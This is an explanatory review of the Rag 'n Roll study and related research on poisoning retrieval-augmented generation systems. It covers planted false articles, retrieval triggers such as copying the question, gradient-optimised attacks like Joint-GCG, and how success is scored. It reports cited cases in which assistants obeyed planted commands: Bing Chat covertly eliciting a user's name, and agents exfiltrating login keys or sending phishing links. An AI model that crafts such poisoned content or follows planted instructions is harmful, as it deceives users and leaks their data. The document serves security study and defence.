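# Rag 'n Roll: testing indirect prompt manipulation on complete retrieval-augmented generation systems

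## How a planted document can change a RAG system's answer

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software looks up text relevant to a user's question in a store of documents and gives that text to a language model along with the question. Developers use RAG to supply facts that the model did not learn in training, such as recent news or the contents of a company's manuals. The answer depends partly on what the store contains, so anyone who can get a document into the store has some chance of changing the answer.

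*Rag 'n Roll* tries to measure that chance. Gianluca De Stefano, Lea Schönherr and Giancarlo Pellegrino, of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, released it as a preprint in August 2024. Chang, Bao and colleagues still cite it as a preprint in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, a paper for USENIX Security 2026. Earlier researchers had mostly looked for ways to push a malicious document up the search ranking. De Stefano and his colleagues ran such attacks against a complete system and checked how often the final answer became the one the attacker wanted.

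Planted documents changed the system's answer far less reliably than a high rank in the search results would suggest. The better attacks produced the attacker's answer in about 40% of cases, or up to 60% counting responses that gave both the false answer and the correct one. Two planted documents that weren't tuned for the search step did about as well as one that was.

### One question's path through the system

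Suppose the knowledge base holds a few thousand Wikipedia articles, as it did in the study, and a user asks for the date of the Battle of Waterloo.

Before anyone asks a question, the system loads each article and cuts it into chunks, pieces that it indexes and can later retrieve separately. LangChain, the company behind a widely used toolkit of the same name, explains in its current RAG guide that a full set of documents often exceeds the amount of text a model can take in at once, and that even when it fits, models can struggle to find one fact in a very long input. An older LangChain quick-start guide uses chunks of 1,000 characters with an overlap of 200 between neighbours, as does the default configuration in *Rag 'n Roll*. Because of the overlap, a sentence cut off at the end of one chunk usually appears whole in the next. The Waterloo article might yield a few dozen chunks, of which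 perhaps two or three give the date. The system cuts up an attacker's article in the same way, so the model receives only the chunks of it that the search retrieves.

The system then has to compare chunks with the question, and one way is to match words. BM25, a scoring formula from the 1990s, scores a chunk by the words it shares with the question, giving more weight to rare words and correcting for length, so "Waterloo" counts for much more than "day". But a passage about "Napoleon's final defeat" may give the right date and still score badly, because it shares almost no words with the question.

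Embeddings address this. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a piece of text, in such a way that texts of similar meaning lie close together. The system computes one for every chunk in advance and one for the question when it arrives. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

sim(q, c) = (q · c) / (‖q‖ ‖c‖)

Here q and c are the lists of numbers for the question and the chunk. The value runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means a closer match. A hybrid system uses both word matching and embeddings and merges their results.

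The retriever, which does the searching, passes on the K chunks with the highest scores. The developer sets K, and Chang and colleagues, for instance, use K = 5. A planted chunk gets through if fewer than K other chunks score higher. The score reflects how well a chunk fits the question, regardless of whether the chunk is true, so a false date for Waterloo fits about as well as the real one.

Some systems add a re-ranker, a slower model that puts the retrieved chunks into a better order. The company deepset, which makes the Haystack toolkit, recommends one especially for systems that merge the results of two retrievers, but warns that it adds some delay. An embedding model processes the question and the chunks separately, so the system can prepare all the chunks beforehand. The usual re-ranker, a cross-encoder, processes the question and a chunk together and has to start afresh for every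 question, so developers run it only on a short list. Like the retriever, a re-ranker judges relevance, so it is unlikely to push down a false article on the right topic.

Finally, the system puts the chunks and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer. Suppose three of the chunks give the date as 18 June 1815 and one gives a different date. Unless the developer has added information about where each chunk came from, nothing in the prompt identifies the genuine ones. The answer may contain either date, both or neither.

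De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino based this sequence on the documentation of LangChain, LlamaIndex and Haystack, three toolkits that developers use to build RAG systems. They combined what they found into one typical architecture and noted the default or recommended setting for each component. The toolkits describe much the same components in different words. In LlamaIndex's *Introduction to RAG*, a chunk is a "node", re-ranking is one of the jobs of a "node postprocessor", and a "response synthesizer" writes the answer. This similarity is a reason to expect similar results across the three toolkits, but the researchers did not confirm this because they built their test application only in LangChain.

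Typical RAG designs have also changed since 2024. A LangChain tutorial now contrasts a chain, which always searches once and answers in a single call to the model, with an agent, in which the model decides when to search. *Rag 'n Roll* tested a fixed pipeline, which is much closer to the chain. In the example from LangChain's current guide, the agent saves the retrieved chunks as files, other model instances each summarise one file, and the main model writes its answer from the summaries. A planted chunk would therefore pass through an extra model before reaching the user. The 2024 experiments cannot show whether this would weaken the falsehood or only make it read more neatly.

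### The attacker's position

"Rag 'n Roll" illustrates the danger with an email assistant that answers Alice's questions from her mailbox. An attacker emails Alice that Bob's address has changed and gives the attacker's own address as the new one. When Alice later asks the assistant for Bob's address, the retriever finds the attacker's message because it matches her question, and the model answers with the attacker's address. Anything Alice sends to that address goes to the attacker instead of Bob.

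The attacker only had to send an email, and Alice need not have read it. The attack may still fail, because Bob's older messages are in the same mailbox and some of them probably contain his real address. If the retriever returns both, the model has to answer from two conflicting addresses, and the attacker can only learn the result by waiting to see whether Alice's mail arrives.

The threat model assumes that an attacker can add documents to the sources the system indexes and can guess a question users are likely to ask, but not how they will word it. The attacker does not know which language model or retriever the system uses, or how the developer has set it up. Without knowing the chunk size, the attacker cannot predict where the system will cut the planted article. In the experiments, the attacker only adds material, and the genuine article with the correct answer stays in place.

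Rag 'n Roll tested the system with questions reworded by GPT-4, both because users choose their own words and because the models had probably seen the original questions in training. Those questions come from a public dataset, and in a check without any attack, every model except GPT-4 did better on the original wording.

The attacker in *Rag 'n Roll* wants the system to give one false answer, chosen in advance, to one question. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) would class this as an attack on integrity with a fixed target. The survey distinguishes such attacks from those that make a system refuse to answer or leak private documents, and from those with a wider target, such as every future question about a given topic. *Rag 'n Roll* does not cover these other attacks. Nearly half of the 64 attack papers classified in the survey have a wider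 target of some kind.

*Rag 'n Roll* assumes an attacker who knows very little about the target system, not even which embedding model it uses. Chang and colleagues also describe their attacker as working blind, with no view of the existing documents and no access to the internals of any model. But their attacker can send text to the system's embedding model and get the numbers back, and so can test a planted text against a question before releasing it. This difference matters when comparing success rates between the two papers.

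An outsider can add a document to a mailbox just by sending an email, and adding one to a system that searches the open web is nearly as easy. In Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, a BBC reporter recounts publishing an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first and cited a contest in South Dakota. He says Google and ChatGPT were repeating the story within 24 hours. The OECD's *ChatGPT and Gemini Spread Misinformation from Fabricated Blog* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, lists ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews among the systems that repeated it.

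The hot dog example was an easy case because the reporter had made up the facts, and presumably no genuine article contradicted him. In the study, the knowledge base always contains the correct answer too, which makes the attacker's job harder. This is closer to the example of Alice's mailbox.

### False statements and planted commands

The reporter's article was false, but it contained no instructions to any AI system. Much of the research on planted text is about such instructions, and *Rag 'n Roll* borrows its vocabulary, which can mislead readers about what the paper tested.

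*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea of attacking a model through the documents it reads, and named it indirect prompt injection. People had previously thought of prompt injection as a user typing a request that overrides the developer's instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that a system with retrieval puts outside text into the same prompt as those instructions, and that a language model does not reliably distinguish information from instructions, so a web page can carry a command. In one demonstration, they opened a page beside Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant at the time, with a hidden prompt instructing the model to get the user's real name without raising suspicion. The assistant began asking friendly questions about the user's plans and work. In another test, planted text made a mock email assistant forward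 the same text to everyone in the user's address book.

They also made Bing Chat give false information by planting text that told the model to summarise its search results wrongly. This sounds closer to *Rag 'n Roll*, but the planted text was again a command, and the attackers did not choose what the wrong summary would say.

The planted documents in *Rag 'n Roll* state a chosen false answer and contain no instructions to the model. The authors first had GPT-4 invent a wrong answer to each question. They then gave it the genuine article, labelled the true answer as an error and the false one as the correction, and asked it to fix the text while keeping everything else as close to the original as possible. The example in their prompt moves the battle of Waterloo to England and dates it 16 January 2020. GPT-4 then had to answer each question from the altered article alone, and the authors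 discarded any case where it did not give the false answer. The remaining articles therefore state the falsehood clearly enough for a model that reads nothing else. When an attack fails in the full system, the cause must lie mostly in the search or in the competing text.

*Rag 'n Roll* nevertheless uses the term "indirect prompt injections" in places, alongside the broader "indirect prompt manipulation" of its subtitle. Later writers distinguish more carefully between prompt injection and poisoning, but they draw the line in different places. *ToxicRAG* (2026) calls the content of its single planted document "declarative misinformation", which it treats as related to prompt injection but distinct from it. Xu and colleagues put the poisoning of a knowledge base and the exploitation of retrieved text in separate classes, and credit Greshake and colleagues with opening up the second. However,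 their classes depend on where an attack first acts, so some attacks that plant commands in a knowledge base count as poisoning. Chang and colleagues treat planting false knowledge as a narrower problem within indirect prompt injection. They cite *Rag 'n Roll* once as evidence that injection attacks have low success rates and once in a list of work on poisoning.

The distinction matters because a command can do things that a falsehood cannot. In a system of several cooperating agents, Chang and colleagues used one poisoned email to get GPT-4o to send out a user's secret login keys in about 80% of trials. The worst a false statement about Waterloo can do directly is produce a wrong answer. The success rates in *Rag 'n Roll* are for wrong answers, so they can't be used to estimate how often a planted command would work in the same pipeline.

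A planted falsehood can be harder to defend against than a planted command. LangChain warns in its guide that no prompt wording fully prevents indirect prompt injection, and suggests some partial measures. One is to tell the model to treat retrieved text purely as data. This may help against a planted command, but a model that follows the instruction will still report a false date, because the date is data. Another is to check that the claims in an answer match the retrieved sources, but an answer that puts Waterloo in 2020 would pass because one of the sources gives that date. LangChain also recommends checking that answers cite the expected documents. That could catch a planted article from an unfamiliar address, but it would not help Alice, whose mailbox is supposed to contain messages from strangers.

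## What counts as a successful attack

To measure how often a planted document works, the researchers needed questions with known answers, a false answer to each, and a rule for deciding which answer a response contained. The measured success rate depends on all three.

### The test questions

*Rag 'n Roll* (De Stefano, Schönherr and Pellegrino, 2024) uses questions from Natural Questions, a public collection of queries that people typed into Google, with Wikipedia pages that answer them. Many of the answers are long, and models rarely repeat a long answer word for word, so the researchers used a subset of 2,655 questions with answers of at most five tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). The test therefore covers short facts such as names and dates, and the results may not carry over to advice or explanations.

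Besides the reworded questions, false answers and false articles, GPT-4 wrote other forms of the answers, such as "Jan 1st, 1970" for "01/01/1970", so that the scoring would not depend on how an answer was written. The researchers continued until they had 120 usable items, then dropped one because the question contained the answer. They put the 119 genuine articles into the knowledge base with 3,000 unrelated documents from the same collection.

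### What the model already knew

The researchers reworded the questions partly because a model may have memorised the answers in training. It could then give the right date for Waterloo regardless of the retrieved text, and so appear more resistant to planted documents than it is.

Rewording a question probably doesn't solve the problem, because a model that knows the date of the battle of Waterloo can give it however the question is worded. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023), models trained on reworded test questions matched GPT-4's scores on three well-known benchmarks, so memorisation can carry over from one wording to another.

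De Stefano and colleagues took the lower accuracy on reworded questions as a sign that the models were biased toward the wording they had seen. But models' answers also vary erratically with wording. In *Same Question, Different Answers*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models, including Llama-3 8B, on paraphrased questions. Average accuracy usually changed by less than five points, but for some models the answers to more than a fifth of the questions switched between right and wrong.

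When the retrieved text is bad, the quality of a model's answer can depend heavily on what the model already knows. *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering* (2026) replaced the relevant facts with facts from an unrelated question. On a scale from 0 to 1, answers scored 0.551 on questions the model could answer without help and 0.006 on questions it could not. The substituted facts were irrelevant rather than deliberately false, so this was not a poisoning test. *ClashEval* (2024) came closer to one by using documents that contradicted a correct answer the model had given from memory. A Llama-3 model kept its own answer in about 21% of these cases, and Claude Opus in about 59%.

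The bias therefore favors true answers, but its size in *Rag 'n Roll* is unknown because neither baseline measures how the model answers the questions without documents. A planted falsehood might succeed more often in a company's private files, because the model hasn't been trained on the facts in them.

Rewording the question can also weaken attacks that copy or imitate its expected wording. *Confundo* (2026) reports that slight rephrasing can halve the effectiveness of a poisoning attack. Rephrasing should matter less for the unoptimised documents in the baseline, because the researchers did not tune them to any wording.

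### Four kinds of answer

A program searched each response for accepted forms of the correct and false answers, then sorted the responses into four groups. "Benign" responses contain only the correct answer, "malicious" responses contain only the false one, "ambiguous" responses contain both, and "inconclusive" responses contain neither.

De Stefano and colleagues considered using a language model to judge the responses, but chose string matching because they had so many to score. *InceptionRAG* (2026) uses the same method, searching for the attacker's answer and a list of paraphrases.

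The researchers used what they call the default configuration for the baselines. The answering model is Llama3-8B, a small open model from Meta, with temperature 0 to minimise random variation. The retriever uses MiniLM-L6-v2, a compact embedding model, to pick K = 6 chunks of up to 1,000 characters each. There is no re-ranker, and all six chunks go into a single prompt.

Rag 'n Roll ran this system once with a clean knowledge base and once with one unoptimised malicious document per question. The counts below are calculated from the published proportions.

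| Outcome | Correct answer present | False answer present | Clean knowledge base | One unoptimised document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | Yes | No | 74.8% (89) | 42.9% (51) |
| Malicious | No | Yes | 0% (0) | 19.3% (23) |
| Ambiguous | Yes | Yes | 0% (0) | 18.5% (22) |
| Inconclusive | No | No | 25.2% (30) | 19.3% (23) |

The strict success rate, which counts only malicious responses, is 19.3%. The inclusive rate, which also counts ambiguous responses, is 37.8%. Many other papers report something like the inclusive rate and call it simply the "attack success rate". For instance, *Addressing Corpus Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on RAG Using Sparse Attention* (2026) counts an attack as successful if the false answer appears anywhere in the response, and counts a response as accurate if the correct answer appears, so a response containing both answers counts as both. The 37.8% figure is therefore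 the one to use when comparing *Rag 'n Roll* with such papers.

In the clean baseline, without an attack, the system failed on a quarter of the questions. It declined to answer in about 14% of all responses, gave an incoherent or invented answer in about 9%, and gave a correct answer that the program did not recognize in about 1%. With the planted documents, refusals were similar, at about 15%, while incoherent or invented answers fell to 2.5%.

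The attack produced 23 malicious responses, but the number of responses without the correct answer rose by 16, from 30 to 46. At least seven of the malicious responses were therefore to questions the system had already failed before the attack, unless the planted articles helped it answer others it had missed. Those seven or more still count as successes for the attacker, but perhaps easier ones, because there was no correct answer to displace.

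A refusal normally counts as a failed attack, but the refusal rate held steady, so more frequent refusals do not explain the low strict success rate. He (2026), in *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge Bases*, tested defences for a system that answers questions about British building rules. Every configuration with a particular answer-checking layer refused between 69% and 80% of the questions under attack. The paper argues that a success rate near zero means little unless the refusal rate is reported with it. Refusals also depend on the model. In *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), gpt-5-mini mostly abstained when it received planted text, while open models such as Llama3 often repeated the false answer.

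### The margin of error

With 119 questions, each question is worth 0.84 percentage points. A different sample of questions from the same source would have given a somewhat different result, and the usual formula for the standard error of a proportion estimates by how much:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.193 × 0.807 / 119) ≈ 0.036

The 95% confidence interval (±1.96 standard errors) is about 12% to 26% for the strict success rate and about 29% to 47% for the inclusive rate of 37.8%.

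Even these intervals are slightly optimistic. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, simulated small tests of language models and found that with 100 questions the standard 95% interval contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval. Here it runs from about 13% to 27%, so the practical difference is small.

The fall in benign responses from 89 to 51 is much too large to be due to chance. But a difference of three or four percentage points between two attacks' success rates is only four or five questions, too few to tell from the totals alone which attack is better. Comparing the results question by question would be more precise, since the researchers tested every attack on the same 119 questions. The intervals also don't account for the effect of wording, because the researchers used only one rewording of each question.

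### When an answer contains both versions

Whether an ambiguous response harms the user depends on the facts and on how the response presents them. Someone who reads that Waterloo took place in 1815 and also in 2020 will ignore the second date. Alice, who asks for Bob's email address and gets two, doesn't know which is right. She may ring Bob to check or pick the newer address. De Stefano and colleagues say only that such a response may count as a success "depending on the circumstances".

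In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025) use a stricter rule, accepting a response only if it gives every correct answer and no misinformation. They argue that including a falsehood could do more harm than leaving out a correct answer. By their rule, the system in *Rag 'n Roll* failed on all 22 ambiguous responses.

Users might notice a contradiction in a response. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (2025) reviews earlier experiments in which a response's internal consistency affected whether people checked it, and phrases such as "I'm not sure" made them more likely to check. A response that openly reports a conflict between sources might have the same effect. However, models often don't signal doubt when they should. In He's experiment, poisoning reduced accuracy by 21.6 points, but the share of strongly assertive answers fell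 by only 4.3 points.

An attacker can also exploit the rule by writing a text that mentions the correct answer to dismiss it. The attack in *Practical Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) puts both answers into the planted text. *ToxicRAG* uses a document that states the accepted answer, describes an invented event that made it obsolete, and cites supposed authorities for the new one. If a model repeats that story, its response contains both answers and a program would label it ambiguous, even though the user has plainly been told something false. This should be less common in *Rag 'n Roll*, where the planted articles are edited copies that replace the correct answer. The ambiguous responses there more likely come from a model that received both the genuine article and the altered one.

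String matching can also misclassify a response that rejects the false answer. For example, a response such as "One document dates the battle to 16 January 2020, but this cannot be right" would count as malicious even under the strict rule, because it contains the false answer and lacks the correct one.

### Mentioning a false answer and endorsing it

Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, measured how much this distinction matters. They used 100 questions from Natural Questions and 100 from HotpotQA, whose questions require combining facts from several articles. Their main answering model was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which is similar to the default model in *Rag 'n Roll*, and it received five passages for each question. The planted passages came from an earlier attack that writes each passage for a specific question.

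For every question they saved four responses: with clean and with poisoned retrieval, each with and without a defence. They scored the responses by string match, then had GPT-4o-mini judge whether each one endorsed the false answer or merely mentioned it. The judge did not know which condition a response came from, and could answer "uncertain". Without a defence, the poisoned systems produced these counts out of 100:

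| Question set | Planted passages per question | False answer present | Judged to endorse it | Judge uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 1 | 60 | 35 | 9 |
| HotpotQA | 5 | 96 | 77 | 10 |
| Natural Questions | 1 | 64 | 42 | 11 |
| Natural Questions | 5 | 92 | 59 | 25 |

Even if every uncertain case counted as an endorsement, the judge's total would be lower than the string-match count in all four rows. With one planted passage on Natural Questions, the judge's total would be 53, compared with 64 by string matching. Part of the gap on HotpotQA arises without any attack, since 17 of the 100 responses contained the false answer even with clean retrieval, compared with 2 on Natural Questions and none in *Rag 'n Roll*.

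The scoring rule also changed which defence looked best. TrustRAG filters suspicious passages and asks the model to resolve conflicts. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, it reduced the number of responses the judge counted as endorsing the false answer from 35 to 11. String matching showed no improvement, with a total of 60 both with and without TrustRAG, because the false answer disappeared from 20 responses and appeared in 20 others. Dahal and Xiong read all 40 pairs of responses and confirmed 16 of the 20 improvements but only 6 of the 20 new failures. In the other 14, the response with TrustRAG mentioned the false answer while questioning or rejecting it.

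With five planted passages, TrustRAG did reduce the string-matching count on HotpotQA, from 96 to 32. The judge found only 9 endorsements among the defended responses. But fewer endorsements don't necessarily mean more useful answers. For 147 of 200 other HotpotQA questions with clean retrieval, the judge could not decide whether TrustRAG's answer was correct.

To check the judge, the authors labelled 100 responses, deliberately including many difficult cases, without seeing which model or method had produced them. Of the 95 responses that had a false answer to look for, the judge was uncertain about 26 and agreed with the human label on 64 of the other 69. Its endorsement counts are therefore reasonable estimates, provided the uncertain cases are reported with them. The judge was much less reliable at deciding whether a response was correct, agreeing with the human label on 50 of the 68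 cases it decided.

These results suggest that the inclusive rate of 37.8% in *Rag 'n Roll* overestimates how often the system endorsed the false answer. They don't show by how much, because Dahal and Xiong used different planted texts and a different retriever. The strict rate of 19.3% could be too high or too low, since it leaves out ambiguous responses that endorse the false answer and may include responses that reject it. Someone would have to read the 45 responses that contained a false answer to find out.

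## Why a high rank does not secure the answer

To do better than with an unoptimised document, an attacker can make the system more likely to retrieve the false statement, or make the model more likely to repeat it once it is in the prompt. The overall chance of success is the product of the two:

P(false answer) = P(retrieved) × P(false answer | retrieved)

The last term is the chance of a false answer when the system has retrieved the planted text. The formula leaves out the rare case where the model makes the same mistake without that text.

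Chang and colleagues measured both how often a system retrieves a planted passage and how often the model then gives the passage's false answer. They planted one false passage for each question, using Natural Questions and an older Meta model, Llama-2-7B. The system retrieved the plain passage for 56% of the questions and gave the false answer to 31%, so the passage worked in about 55% of the cases where the model received it. Copying the question in front of the passage raised retrieval to 99% and false answers to 58%, which is about 59% of the cases where the model received the passage. The attack's success nearly doubled, almost entirely because the system retrieved the passage more often. Retrieval can hardly rise above 99%, so nearly all the remaining failures happen when the model writes its answer.

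### Five ways to push a document up the ranking

De Stefano and colleagues found eleven papers on attacks against search and re-ranking, but only three came with the code or data needed to reproduce the attack. They tested those three attacks, along with a simple baseline from two of the papers and a rewriting method of their own.

Query+, the simple method, copies the target question into the document. For example, a false article on Waterloo would contain "When was the battle of Waterloo?", and any search method that compares texts with the question will score that passage highly.

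ASC comes from *Adversarial Semantic Collisions* (Song, Rush and Shmatikov, 2020), which looks for text that a model scores as close in meaning to a question although a person would see no connection. The attacker needs full access to the model and uses its gradients (which show how small changes to the input would change the score) to keep finding better words until the score stops rising. The "aggressive" version produces strings of unrelated words. The "natural" version also uses a language model to keep the text plausible as English, which limits how high the score can go.

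PAT is for attackers who can't see inside the ranking model. Liu, Kang and colleagues (2022), in *Order-Disorder*, send queries to the hidden model, record how it ranks the results, and train an imitation model on those rankings. They then build a trigger against the imitation and expect it to work on the original. The trigger has to compete with passages that already rank well for the question, and should read fairly fluently.

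IDEM, from *Towards Imperceptible Document Manipulations against Neural Ranking Models* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2023), places more emphasis on stealth. A language model writes short sentences that connect the question to the document. IDEM tries each sentence at every possible position and keeps the sentence and position that best balance relevance and coherence. An imitation of the ranking model helps choose among the finished sentences but not write them, so a poor imitation harms IDEM less.

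In the fifth method, Phi3, a small Microsoft model, rewrites the whole article as a search-engine marketer would. The new version is meant to rank well for the question and make the false answer easy to see. This is the only one of the five methods designed to influence the generated answer as well as the ranking.

### What the original papers measured

Song and colleagues tested ASC on 50 search topics and a collection of newspaper articles. They inserted the trigger into irrelevant articles ranked between 900 and 1,000. The aggressive version moved 49.9% of them into the top ten, and the natural version moved 12.3%.

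Chen and colleagues compared the other three published methods on 1,000 web-search questions, using passages that a re-ranker had placed between 51st and 100th. Query+, which needs no imitation of the re-ranker, moved 86.9% of these passages into the top ten. With a good imitation, IDEM moved up to 87.4% and PAT 30.6%. With an imitation trained on a different set of questions, IDEM fell to 65.3% and PAT to 2.7%.

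The ranking tests started with passages that ranked poorly, whereas the false articles in *Rag 'n Roll* are close copies of genuine articles on the right topic and so need much less help from a trigger. The gap between the ranking rate of 86.9% and the answer rate of 38.7% therefore does not measure how much the language model blocked.

The attacks also targeted re-rankers, which produced all these ranking scores, whereas the default configuration in *Rag 'n Roll* uses only an embedding model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their attack works only if the initial search passes the document on, which they did not test. There is also some reason to doubt that triggers carry over between models. None of the ASC texts that Song and colleagues built against one language model worked on a model with different pretraining, although the test was of paraphrase recognition rather than search.

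### Results in the complete system

The table gives results for the default configuration with the trigger placed directly before the false answer. The inclusive rates are sums of the published proportions. The last column is the average number of planted chunks among the six the model received.

| Attack | Strict success rate | Inclusive success rate | Correct answer only | Neither answer | Planted chunks |
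|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Query+ | 38.7% | 58.0% | 38.7% | 3.4% | 2.6 |
| IDEM | 37.0% | 53.0% | 35.3% | 11.8% | 2.5 |
| PAT | 24.4% | 42.0% | 42.0% | 16.0% | 2.1 |
| ASC, aggressive | 18.5% | 33.6% | 49.6% | 16.8% | 2.0 |
| ASC, natural | 18.5% | 31.9% | 47.9% | 20.2% | 2.0 |
| Unoptimised document | 19.3% | 37.8% | 42.9% | 19.3% | 1.9 |

Only Query+ and IDEM come near the 40% and 60% given in the abstract of *Rag 'n Roll*. PAT beat the unoptimised document by six questions out of 119, and both versions of ASC did one question worse, which is well within the sampling error. De Stefano and colleagues only plot the Phi3 rewrite's results for this configuration, without exact numbers, but they name it and Query+ as the two best methods.

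So copying the question worked at least as well as any more elaborate method. Query+, IDEM and PAT also came in the order the ranking test would suggest, although the percentages aren't comparable. But Query+ is easy to spot. Chen and colleagues asked computer science students whether documents had been tampered with. The students judged Query+ documents normal only 36% of the time, compared with 69% for untouched documents and 64% to 78% for IDEM.

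Query+ also displaced fewer correct answers than its success rate suggests. Compared with the unoptimised document, it produced 23 more malicious responses but only five fewer benign ones. Most of the increase came from inconclusive responses, which fell from 23 to 4. The copied question probably helped the system find a chunk with a clear answer in cases where the model would otherwise have given an inconclusive response.

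De Stefano and colleagues conclude that the language model is mostly responsible for the low success rates, and call it the "last line of defense". This doesn't explain why ASC failed, because the model received about as many planted chunks with ASC as with no trigger. The trigger had already failed in the search. The explanation is more plausible for Query+ and IDEM, since more planted text got through and the model still often answered correctly. But the researchers reported only the average number of planted chunks, and a planted chunk may come from a part of the article that doesn't mention the false answer. Without knowing how often the model received the false statement, nobody can calculate the two terms of the formula for these attacks.

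### When splitting separates the trigger from the false answer

An attacker who puts the target question at the top of a long article about Waterloo raises the score of the first chunk only. The false date may be in the tenth chunk, whose score does not change. In the worst case, the first chunk takes a place in the prompt but contains nothing about the date.

Earlier attacks usually put the trigger at the start of the document, which makes sense when the whole document is one short passage. But when a system splits a document into chunks, an attacker who doesn't know the chunk size can't predict where the chunk containing the false statement will start. De Stefano and colleagues therefore tried placing the trigger immediately before the false statement, where chunking is unlikely to separate the two.

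On average, this raised the share of malicious responses by half, from 18.3% to 27.4%, although Rag 'n Roll states that it typically doubles the share. PAT's share more than doubled, from 10.9% to 24.4%, while Query+ rose from 23.5% to 38.7% and IDEM from 21.8% to 37.0%. IDEM normally chooses its own position, but the results list it under both placements. Aggressive ASC produced malicious responses to three more questions, and natural ASC to one fewer.

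With the trigger at the start of the article, the model received an average of 1.94 planted chunks, compared with 1.92 without a trigger. The triggers therefore barely improved retrieval overall, however well they had done in the original ranking tests.

### Product recommendations

*Can It Reach the Generator?* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap between partial and complete tests of attacks on shopping assistants. The attacker edits a product's description so that the assistant will recommend the product. Earlier researchers put the edited description straight into the model's prompt, which assumes the edit doesn't affect the search.

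Yin and colleagues tested attacks on a three-stage system using Amazon product data. A retriever picks ten products, a re-ranker orders them, and a language model sees the top five and recommends three. They ran each attack on 200 queries with BM25 and 200 with an embedding model, each time editing the product that ranked tenth before the attack. For comparison, they also ran the attacks with the edited product guaranteed a place among the ten retrieved. The figures below are averages over the two retrievers.

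| Attack | Retrieved in top ten | In top five after re-ranking | Recommended | Recommended if retrieval is guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed override instruction | 59.3% | 20.5% | 14.8% | 43.5% |
| CORE-Review | 92.3% | 61.3% | 46.8% | 55.0% |
| CORE-Reason | 94.8% | 67.5% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| TAP | 88.3% | 43.0% | 40.3% | 56.8% |
| Three gradient-based attacks | 71–77% | 2–5% | 1–2% | 1–2% |

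The fixed instruction lost the most because it diluted the description with text unrelated to the query. In CORE-Review, CORE-Reason and TAP, a second language model writes the planted text and improves it using the target's responses. This text stays closer to the query. CORE-Reason did slightly better with real retrieval than with a guaranteed place because its text repeats the user's query several times, much as Query+ does.

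The gradient-based attacks succeeded about 2% of the time or less even when retrieval was guaranteed, and real retrieval made little further difference. Yin and colleagues nonetheless describe the attacks as collapsing in the full system. The re-ranker was still running when retrieval was guaranteed, so it may have stopped them.

For the four stronger attacks, most losses happened before the final prompt. When the edited product did reach the model, it was among the three recommendations in 72% to 94% of cases. A model choosing three of five products at random would include it 60% of the time, so the text was less persuasive than those rates suggest. The recommendations also had no true answer for the edit to contradict, unlike a question about the date of Waterloo, and one model, Qwen3-8B, did both the re-ranking and the recommending. The results are good evidence that an edit meant to influence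 the model can hurt retrieval, but weaker evidence about how models handle contradictory facts.

Rank still matters to some extent after retrieval. When Yin and colleagues moved the edited product from tenth to sixth place in a fixed list, the language model recommended it more often. The re-ranker, however, tended to favour it in tenth place.

### Planted commands and planted facts

Chang and colleagues consider retrieval the main obstacle, whereas De Stefano and colleagues think it is the model. The two teams planted different kinds of text.

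In their main experiments, Chang and colleagues planted a command to give a fixed one-word answer whatever the question. The command is unrelated to Waterloo or any other topic, so its embedding is far from the question's. Across 11 public collections, the system never retrieved it without a trigger. With a ten-token trigger, the command ranked in the top five for 94% of questions on average. When it did, most of the 11 open models they tested gave the fixed answer almost every time.

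A false article about Waterloo is on topic, so it has a good chance of retrieval without a trigger. But it then has to compete with the genuine article, and a false date, unlike a command, cannot instruct the model to disregard other sources.

Stronger models are also less certain to obey a retrieved command. In tests with an email agent built on GPT-4o, the system always retrieved the command to give a fixed answer, but the agent complied in only 2% of trials with the optimised trigger and 16% when the attackers also added the user's question. The outcome depended heavily on the command. A single agent ran the attacker's code in 2% to 4% of trials but sent a phishing link to all the user's contacts in more than 90%.

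Planted text was harder to get retrieved when many genuine documents matched the question well. To reach the top five, it has to outrank the fifth-best genuine passage. In MS MARCO, a large collection of web passages, that passage had an average similarity to the question of 0.82 when the attack failed and 0.75 when it succeeded.

Chang and colleagues tested only search by embeddings, without hybrid search or a re-ranker, and say that either might weaken the attack. Their triggers also transferred unevenly between embedding models. Triggers built on OpenAI's model worked for 74% of questions on average across the models tested, but those built on a small Qwen model worked for only 10% on OpenAI's. An attacker therefore needs to know or guess roughly which embedding model the system uses. Query+ avoids that problem but depends on the wording of the search query. When the email agent rewrote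 the user's question before searching, its success rate at getting one type of command retrieved fell to 56%.

### Optimising for both steps

De Stefano and colleagues did not take their results as proof that RAG systems are safe. They expected later attacks to target the model's answer as well as the ranking. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) built such an attack in *Joint-GCG*, which assumes the attacker has full access to both the embedding model and the language model.

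The method adds a string of tokens to a false passage and improves it repeatedly. At each step, it calculates which token changes would bring the passage closer to the question and which would make the language model more likely to give the false answer. The search model and the language model divide text into tokens differently, so the method translates one model's calculations into the other's vocabulary before combining them. It adjusts the balance between the two according to how the passage's search score compares with those of genuine passages.

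Before optimisation, the passages contained a copy of the question, as in Query+. In a test on MS MARCO, the system retrieved 98% of these passages, but only 51% changed the answer with Llama3-8B and 49% with Qwen2-7B. This supports De Stefano and colleagues' view of the model more directly than their own results do, because half the attacks failed even though retrieval was almost certain. After optimisation, the success rates rose to 94.0% and 96.3%, respectively.

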